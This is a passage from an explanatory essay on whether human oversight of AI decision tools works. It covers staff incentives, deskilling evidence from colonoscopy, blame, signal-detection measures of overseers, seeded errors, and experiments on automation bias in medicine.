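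Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the incentives that undermine oversight. The EDPS gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2016 to 2019 compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS classes this as a failure of intentions because it believes the staff had the power and the understanding to override the system. That seems a little hard on the staff, since management had set the targets, and someone who wants to be careful but would miss a target by 40% lacks time more than motivation.

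People can also have formal authority to intervene but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, so it is hard to say which obstacle mattered most.

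Even where managers allow overrides, disagreeing with a system can involve more work and risk than agreeing with it. The EDPS notes that overseers may hold back because the system might later turn out to have been right. Sterz and colleagues add that people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand even when they know it is wrong, if they think they could not explain themselves well. But accountability can also make people more attentive, so dropping reports altogether could make them less careful. The benefits office could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of decisions, including agreements, so that disagreeing takes no more work than agreeing. It could also tell caseworkers whether their overrides turned out to be right, and make clear that it won't punish a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong.

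The content of the job matters as well as its pace. Drawing on work psychology, Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers need varied tasks, some autonomy and feedback on their work. They warn that people in badly designed jobs may stop trying to stay informed, or may override outputs just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, though it would not stop someone with bad ones. In the air traffic control example by Gaube and colleagues, supervisors watch each controller's workload and can divide a busy sector of airspace or merge quiet ones. Few offices have this safeguard, but a benefits office could do something similar by moving files between caseworkers when a backlog builds up.

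All of this costs money, and demanding it for every piece of software would be wasteful. A follow-up checklist from the EDPS (2026) recommends oversight in proportion to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and lighter ones elsewhere. The checklist is for EU institutions, though the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful to companies too.

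### Does using AI erode the skill needed to check it?

Good working conditions may not be enough if overseers gradually lose the ability to judge a case for themselves. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it. Bainbridge made this argument about process plants in 1983, but evidence from people who work with AI is recent and limited.

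The best-known study is Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors were highly experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

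Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This looks like a loss of skill, but the study's design cannot rule out other explanations. The comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out. The paper's counts imply 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

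A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could be due to chance. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for the mix of patients and other factors. The trial could have missed a modest change, particularly among the less experienced doctors, some of whom did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

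Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people stop using the system. That would be good for patients if a hospital gave up its AI, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because an overseer has to judge independently while still using the system regularly. Neither study measured how well doctors caught the AI's errors, which is a different task from finding growths unaided.

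In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical literature, Sánchez (2026) classes the evidence of lost skill as a "signal", a label for findings that rest on one study or on designs open to confounding. Replying to letters about their own study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute that losing unaided skill must be harmful. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and may turn their attention to something else, such as examining the bowel more completely. In their view, the change becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the system is unavailable or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with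 the AI switched off.

This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, and an office could adopt it without waiting for better trials. A caseworker might assess one application in ten without seeing the mark, then look at it before deciding, so that no applicant loses whatever help the tool gives. The office would also see how well its staff can still do the job. But those 100 applications a month would take longer, so unless the office lowered its target, caseworkers would rush the files meant to keep them in practice.

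### Who gets blamed when oversight fails

When an organisation neglects these conditions, the overseer may also be held responsible for the result. M. C. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisations behind it, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Gaube and colleagues describe responsibility moving from designers or organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats.

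Elish's argument depends on the difficulty of the job. The EDPS quotes her view that people do badly when they have to jump into an emergency at the last minute, as in an Air France crash. It also describes how an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction had impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's design did not do enough to ensure that safety drivers paid attention. The driver's lapse was real, so this is not purely a case of someone being blamed for what she could not control, but an account that ended with her would leave out the flaws in Uber's design.

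Sterz and colleagues' conditions help to separate fair blame from unfair. According to them, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer who lacks any one of these is not responsible for failing to prevent the harm, even if preventing it is their job. Responsibility can also be shared. If the benefits office's managers knew that nine minutes was too short for a proper check and could have changed the target, they are responsible for the errors that followed, perhaps along with a caseworker who did not bother to open the files.

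Overseers seem to feel the difference between having a real choice and not having one. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. This finding is about how overseers see themselves, whereas Elish worries about how employers, courts and the public see them. Someone reading the file months later may not know that the caseworker had no real choice.

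The benefits office can make unfair blame less likely by recording, along with each decision, what the caseworker could see, how long they had, and whether anyone had already reported the same fault. If it records only who confirmed each mark, an investigator will find a caseworker's name next to every error but no record of the target they had to meet.

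## How can anyone tell whether oversight works?

A full record of what each caseworker saw and decided would help the benefits office assign blame fairly, but it would not show whether the caseworkers improved the decisions. To judge that, the office has to compare its decisions with those it would have made by following the tool, and ideally also with those its caseworkers would have made on their own.

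Gaube and colleagues describe several levels at which oversight can succeed. The least demanding is a safe handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. Detecting the system's errors and overriding them is harder. The hardest is *complementarity*, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

### Why the override rate shows so little

An override rate doesn't show whether caseworkers reverse the right marks, though managers may be tempted to use it as a measure of oversight because software can easily calculate it. Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 marks in a month, 50 of them wrong, and each reverses 40, an override rate of 4%. If one reverses only wrong marks, ten errors remain. If the other reverses marks at random, about 86 remain, because most of those reversals turn correct marks into errors.

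Trends are no easier to interpret. If the reversal rate falls from 4% to 1%, the vendor may have improved the tool, or the caseworkers may have stopped opening the files. Requiring a minimum rate would do more harm than good, because caseworkers could meet it by reversing decisions arbitrarily.

### Hits and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to measure how well overseers detect errors. Psychologists use the theory to study how people tell a signal from background noise, and here the signal is an error in the system's output. Overriding a wrong output is a hit, letting it stand is a miss, and overriding a correct output is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs the overseer overrides, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs they override.

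Consider a caseworker who catches 60% of the wrong marks and reverses 10% of the right ones:

| | Caseworker reverses the mark | Caseworker lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Mark is wrong (50) | 30 hits | 20 misses |
| Mark is right (950) | 95 false alarms | 855 correct decisions to leave it |

The office ends up with 115 errors, 20 that the caseworker missed and 95 that the caseworker created. If it had followed the tool blindly, it would have had 50. The caseworker catches most of the tool's errors, but the tool makes 19 right marks for every wrong one, so even a modest false alarm rate can create more errors than the caseworker catches.

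The same arithmetic gives a general rule. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, the overseer removes H × e errors per output and adds F × (1 − e). Oversight therefore reduces errors only if

H × e > F × (1 − e).

If H is 60% and e is 5%, F has to be below about 3.2%. The F for the caseworker in the table is three times that limit.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer can have many false alarms because they are bad at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or because they override on thin evidence. Signal detection theory separates these. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the *criterion*, c, is where the overseer draws the line between them, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models acting as overseers, explains. The standard formulas are

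d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28. The caseworker's sensitivity is therefore about 1.5, where 0 would mean guessing. Their criterion is about 0.5, and a higher criterion would mean they wanted more evidence before reversing a mark.

This caseworker could do better without becoming any more perceptive. To minimise errors, they should reverse a mark only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. The odds are 19 to 1 that the mark is right before they open the file, so they need evidence that is more than 19 times as likely if the mark is wrong as if it is right. The usual model assumes that the evidence for wrong and right marks follows two bell curves of equal width, which puts the best criterion at ln(19)/d′, or about 1.9.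 The caseworker would then catch about six errors and add about three, leaving 47 instead of 115.

That is much better than 115 but only slightly better than 50, and it is the best this caseworker can do. They would have to assess 1,000 files to remove three errors. An overseer with a sensitivity of 3 and the best criterion would catch about 35 errors and add about six. Making errors easier to recognise, such as by putting the payslip in the file, therefore seems far more promising than telling people to be more sceptical, which mostly lowers their criterion.

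The model may understate how well caseworkers correct errors in real offices, because it assumes that all wrong marks are equally hard to recognise. If ten of the 50 are obvious because the applicants have phoned to explain, a caseworker who reverses only those will remove ten errors and add almost none.

### When some errors matter more than others

The calculation also assumes that every override of a wrong output is right. That holds for a mark with two possible values, but a caseworker who rejects a wrong benefit amount may replace it with another wrong amount. And it assumes that a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. If they don't, each side of the rule needs a weight:

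H × e × (harm of a miss) > F × (1 − e) × (harm of a false alarm).

The caseworker with 30 hits and 95 false alarms does more good than harm if a miss is more than 3.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. Such a ratio is plausible in some jobs. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* describes software that flags pill-dispensing errors, where a false alarm may cause a minor disruption but a miss could let the wrong medicine go out.

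Whether a miss is worse than a wrong reversal depends on which mark the tool gave. Missing a wrong "suspect" mark can leave an honest applicant without money, but so can reversing a right "sound" mark. It therefore makes more sense for the benefits office to apply the rule to each kind of mark separately. Suppose the tool marks 100 applications as suspect, 30 of them wrongly, and 900 as sound, 20 of them wrongly. Among the suspect files, the caseworker in the table would catch 18 errors and add seven, cutting the total from 30 to 19. Among the sound files, the same caseworker would catch 12 errors and add 88, raising the total from 20 to 96. The office would do better to have this person check only the suspect files and to look for wrong "sound" marks in some other way.

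Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) accounts for this in a test of an AI model that reviewed drafts of financial figures. A full check was counted as 27 minutes and an escaped error as ten hours, so checking every draft saved time only if more than 4.5% were defective. The threshold for a benefits office would depend on how much time its own checks and errors take, and a human reviewer may behave quite differently from an AI one.

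### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use advice from AI usually use different terms for the same outcomes. *Overreliance* is following the system when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. The overreliance rate is 1 − H and the underreliance rate is F, so the caseworker in the table has rates of 40% and 10%, respectively. *Appropriate reliance* means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

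Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that objectively measured whether people rely on AI appropriately, and found little agreement on how to do it. Ten took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the system's advice with the person's final decision. This comparison can't show whether a caseworker who accepts correct advice checked it carefully or simply clicked. Another ten therefore also recorded what people thought before they saw the advice, and concentrated on cases in which the person and the system initially disagreed. The remaining two measured whether the system's influence was beneficial or harmful overall.

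To see what the first opinion adds, suppose a caseworker writes down a view on 200 files before seeing the tool's mark:

| Caseworker's first view | Tool's mark | Files | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 170 | Right in all 170 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Right in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Right in 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Wrong in both |

When the caseworker was wrong and the tool right, they switched to the right answer 12 times out of 20, so their *relative AI reliance* is 60%. When they were right and the tool wrong, they kept their answer 6 times out of 8, so their *relative self-reliance* is 75%. They were right on 178 files alone and 188 with the tool, but the tool alone was right on 190, so this is not complementarity. The caseworker's final decision matched the tool's mark 93% of the time, but none of these results can be worked out from that figure alone.

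Eight of the studies in the review reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither figure shows whether the person was right to agree or switch. Thirteen studies measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. If a study measures only overreliance, an interface that makes people reject all advice will look perfect. Questionnaires about trust do not solve these problems, since people can express great trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

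Conditions in the experiments also differ from those in most offices. Twenty of the 22 used people without relevant expertise, and about a third used a simulated AI. In twenty, participants had to decide before seeing the advice, which the better measures require. A caseworker who normally sees the mark as soon as the file opens may work differently if they have to decide first, so this procedure may change the behaviour being measured.

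### Planting errors to see who catches them

An office can estimate false alarms with fairly little work. The caseworker with 30 hits reversed 125 marks, few enough for a senior colleague to re-examine them all. Misses are harder to find because they are scattered among the 875 marks that the caseworker confirmed. If the colleague rechecked 100 of those at random, they would find two or three errors, too few for a reliable estimate of how many the caseworker missed.

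A *seeded error* is a known wrong output placed among real ones to test whether overseers catch it. If the office seeded 20 wrong marks a month, it would have 120 results after six months, enough to estimate the share caught to within about nine percentage points. The office would have to remove each seeded mark before it affected a payment. It should also seed both kinds of error. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* describes an experiment in which education experts corrected deliberately harsh grades less fully when the grades were labelled as an AI's, but the label made no clear difference for lenient grades.

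Researchers on airport baggage screening have studied a similar problem, because screeners look for weapons that hardly ever appear. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in one simulated baggage task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. It also describes a remedy that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Their participants searched 1,000 X-ray images, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among these, half of them with a target, and told participants how they had done on the bursts. Participants no longer missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity (the ability to tell images with a target from those without) hardly changed. Two later studies, one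 on baggage screeners and one on specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer, found that bursts improved sensitivity as well.

Chen and Howe tested a steadier version for breast screening, with volunteers looking for faint shapes in simulated images. Targets appeared in 4% of the test images, and the researchers added images with known targets until 44% of all images contained one. Compared with having two people view each image, the added targets raised both hits and false alarms but did not convincingly improve volunteers' ability to tell images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial but concluded they could not recommend one. The experiments were small, with 34 participants each.

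Seeded errors can therefore change how an overseer works as well as measure it. An office that only wants to measure should seed few errors. Adding 20 a month, for example, would raise the share of wrong marks from 5% to just under 7%. Seeding few errors also limits the loss of trust that Bainbridge expected from artificial failures. Chen and Howe told participants about the added targets because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists, and an office would probably have to be equally open with its staff.

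Seeded errors must also resemble real ones. Chen and Howe cite a finding that people looking for any tool were better at spotting a rare tool if another tool appeared often, while a frequent water bottle did not help people find a rare gun. A caseworker who catches every seeded arithmetic mistake may still miss the AI tool's misjudgement of seasonal workers, and nobody can seed kinds of error that have not yet been thought of.

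### Why rare errors are easy to miss

According to research summarised by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, when targets are rare, people mainly come to want more evidence before they report one, rather than becoming less able to tell targets from other items. Professional screeners respond in much the same way as novices. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but that a target's frequency had the stronger effect.

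Feedback also affects this. Caruso and colleagues describe a study of road hazards in which people became more reluctant to report hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they were told after each trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count borderline cases as targets when targets were rare. A caseworker who is told the true result of every file may therefore learn mainly that the tool is nearly always right.

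An organisation can change that lesson by choosing which cases to give feedback on. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on a platform where people classify images of blood cells. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled. People also got feedback on images with known answers, of which either 20% or 50% showed cancerous cells. They missed fewer cancerous cells when the share was 50%.

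Adding reviewers is a less reliable remedy. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images. A majority vote of seven students appeared to miss even more. If each person is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority will usually miss it too.

A strict criterion is sometimes right, however. It is usually a mistake in cancer screening, where a miss can be fatal. But in the benefits office, if misses and false alarms do equal harm, the best criterion for a caseworker of modest sensitivity is stricter than most people would guess. The office should decide how harmful each kind of error is before it tries to make its staff more suspicious.

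### Testing whether an organisation complies

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight without saying how an auditor should test for it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect methods to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias, whether they have had training, and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but the benefits office could answer yes to every question even as its caseworkers increased the number of errors from 50 to 115.

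An experiment would show whether overseers detect errors and override them correctly, but it would need people who know how to design and interpret such studies, and the results might not apply to another office. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, for instance after a system update or a change of staff. They worry that small businesses will struggle with the uncertainty. They also worry that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible.

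A legal minimum for the share of errors caught would not solve this, because a caseworker who reversed every mark would catch every error and create 950 new ones. A limit on false alarms would also have to vary with the error rate, because the same caseworker does harm when reviewing files with few errors and good when reviewing files with many.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. A simple way to do this would be to add the measurements to the checklist. An auditor could ask the benefits office for its estimates of the tool's error rate, the hit rate on seeded errors and the false alarm rate on re-examined overrides, and when it last updated them. An office with no figures would at least have to admit that it did not know whether its oversight worked. Langer and colleagues report that participants in the Dagstuhl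 seminar also wanted evaluations to cover long-term performance and whether overseers follow the agreed procedures.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these measures depend on someone knowing which outputs were wrong. The office knows this for seeded errors because it made them. For real files, it could ask experts, as medical researchers do. Three specialists, for example, had labelled the blood cells that Epping and colleagues used. A panel of experienced caseworkers could assess a sample of applications without seeing the tool's mark or the first caseworker's decision, since either could sway them. Where panel members disagree, the office should not score anyone's decision as a hit or a miss.

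Waiting for later evidence of whether a decision was right is less reliable. A tax record might eventually show that an applicant was honest, but the office is more likely to hear about applicants who appeal than about those who give up.

Some disagreements are about values, and more evidence won't settle them. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) notes that psychologists already describe how people recognize discrimination in terms of sensitivity and response bias. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that overseers' detection of unfair outputs can be measured in the same way, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a list of four men and three women failed the provider's 80% test, so an overseer who accepts it has missed an error by that standard. The same overseer is right if a gap counts as unfair only when it is too large to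 be due to chance.

Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that different definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, so a better test would not remove the need to choose among them. An employer that reports how often its overseers catch unfair outputs should say which definition it used and who chose it. Job applicants have at least as strong a claim as the vendor to help make that choice.

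## How often do people catch an AI system's errors in experiments?

Researchers choose the cases in an experiment, so unlike the benefits office, they usually know which of an AI system's outputs are wrong and can count how many errors people catch. The counts vary widely with the task, the people and the system. They also vary because some studies include every wrong output, while others include only those where the person had the right answer before seeing the system's. In most of these experiments, one person both uses and oversees the system.

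### Better than people alone, but not better than both

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

The experiments scored performance on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. For example, if caseworkers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a g of 0.64 is a gain of 3.2 points.

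Across 370 results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Both results hold for the caseworker who wrote down a view on 200 files before seeing the tool's marks, and who did better with the tool than alone but worse than the tool by itself. Only the second comparison tests for complementarity, but the first matters most where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to a machine.

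The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

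These averages cover very different experiments. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and in those tasks people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination seemed to do better (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results this could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the AI may help people somewhat less than the average of 0.64 suggests.

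### Which disagreements have to go right

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when complementarity occurs. Suppose a person forms an opinion, sees the system's answer and then decides, and always keeps an answer that both share. Only disagreements can then make a difference. The person does better than the system if they keep their own answer rightly more often than wrongly. They do better than they would have done alone if they switch to the system's answer rightly more often than wrongly. Complementarity requires both:

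rightly kept > wrongly kept, and rightly switched > wrongly switched.

The caseworker with the 200 files met only the second condition. They were right in 12 of the 14 cases where they switched, but in only 6 of the 14 where they kept their own view.

When the system is more accurate than the overseer, meeting the first condition also meets the second. This restates the rule about hits and false alarms, since an overseer makes such a system more accurate only if their overrides are right more often than wrong.

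Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Their counts give the following rates:

| What the doctors assessed | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 84% | 9% | No |
| Heart traces | 59% | 14% | No |
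| Spinal X-rays | 19% | 10% | Yes |
| Possible gut bleeding | 63% | 15% | No |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 66% | 15% | No |
| Ulcerative colitis | 66% | 22% | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | 23% | 36% | Yes |

In all four studies without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. The doctors fell behind it mainly because they kept most of their wrong answers when it was right, which is underreliance. Having to commit to an answer first may have made them more stubborn. They also kept at least 84% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, which does not fit well with Campagner and colleagues' explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong system erodes people's willingness to correct it. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, including all four of these.

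### Learning when to trust a system

People can hardly learn when to overrule an AI system if they never find out the right answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any of their conditions.

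When people received feedback, they and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether the advice was right. However, none of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

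This seems to conflict with the research on rare targets, in which feedback on every case can make people more reluctant to report a target. The error rate could explain the difference. Someone working with an AI that is wrong in one case in four soon sees where it fails. A caseworker whose tool is right 95% of the time would learn of one error in every 20 files, and in a real office might not learn of it until months later. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help only when it is accurate and timely, and when the cases contain clues to whether the person or the AI is right.

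### Wrong suggestions and missing warnings

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

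| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group wrongly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. This shows that experts can be misled, but it's a poor guide to how often that happens in a clinic, because nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong after an initial run of correct ones, and no patient depended on the ratings. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, without a baseline for unaided readers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have an unaided baseline, and wrong AI advice took accuracy significantly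 below it.

A system can also mislead people by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. If the effect is real, a caseworker will probably read a file less closely once the tool has marked it "sound".

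Other experiments report much lower figures, partly because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a clinical threshold to the side the AI's was on. 29 of these changes corrected an error and 38 introduced one. The paper reports the 38 new errors as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But that is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled the pathologists. Time pressure didn't change the rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

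People may defer to wrong advice whoever gives it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. A caseworker would therefore not necessarily be more critical of advice from a senior colleague than of advice from an AI.

### Doctors working with language models

A radiologist can check a highlighted region by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis or treatment plan that a language model has written in fluent prose can take almost as much reasoning as working out the answer from scratch.

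In an early randomised trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test why doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than the model alone.

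Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer. It also summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial clearly showed doctors with AI outperforming the AI alone.

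Another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews tested the effect of deliberately wrong advice on 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group could consult a language model's unaltered suggestions on six written cases, while the other got suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six. The second group reasoned less accurately. The course therefore did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, but it is unclear whether it helped at all because the trial had no untrained group.

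Overreliance is harder to measure when a system makes its own mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant built on GPT-4o that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, and the researchers chose at random whether the doctor could see the suggestions. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

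When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The cases were difficult, and the same symptoms presumably misled both doctor and machine. Only the gap of 17 percentage points could be due to the assistant, and even that might be chance. The trial was small, one of its authors is affiliated with the assistant's maker, and the unaided doctors could not look anything up. Its comparison is still valuable, because a study that only counts how often people agree with wrong advice will attribute to the system errors they would have made anyway.

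### When people reject good advice

In several recent studies, people lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, which is what researchers worry about most. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They answered alone, then saw an answer from a system built on the Llama 4 language model, with passages from textbooks and guidelines, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

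Doctors switched to the system's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They therefore made the wrong choice about 35% of the time in both situations. Because the system was right on about seven questions out of eight, the doctors passed up good advice 61 times but gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 17 times, and they would have scored higher by always using the system's answer.

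Those 17 cases still matter for oversight because in 15 of them the doctor thought that at least one cited passage supported the system's wrong answer. Doctors kept their right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they saw such support, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none. Citations are meant to make checking easier, but a passage about the right disease can make a wrong answer look as though someone has already checked it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. All the doctors also answered alone first, so some of the overall gain may have come from considering the question a second time.

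A study with a stronger model also found underreliance. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025; revised version includes tests from 2026) gave 101 American doctors six cases each, based on real requests for specialist advice. Each doctor wrote two treatment plans with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher with AI than with conventional resources, but lower than plans leading models produced alone.

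Some doctors with access to GPT-5.4 never used it, and those who did averaged fewer than two exchanges per case. They often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made. Adding all its recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's, so the doctors were contributing something the model lacked. The automatic scoring was strict about omissions, however, and may have penalised doctors for not writing down things they would do routinely.

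### What the experiments leave out

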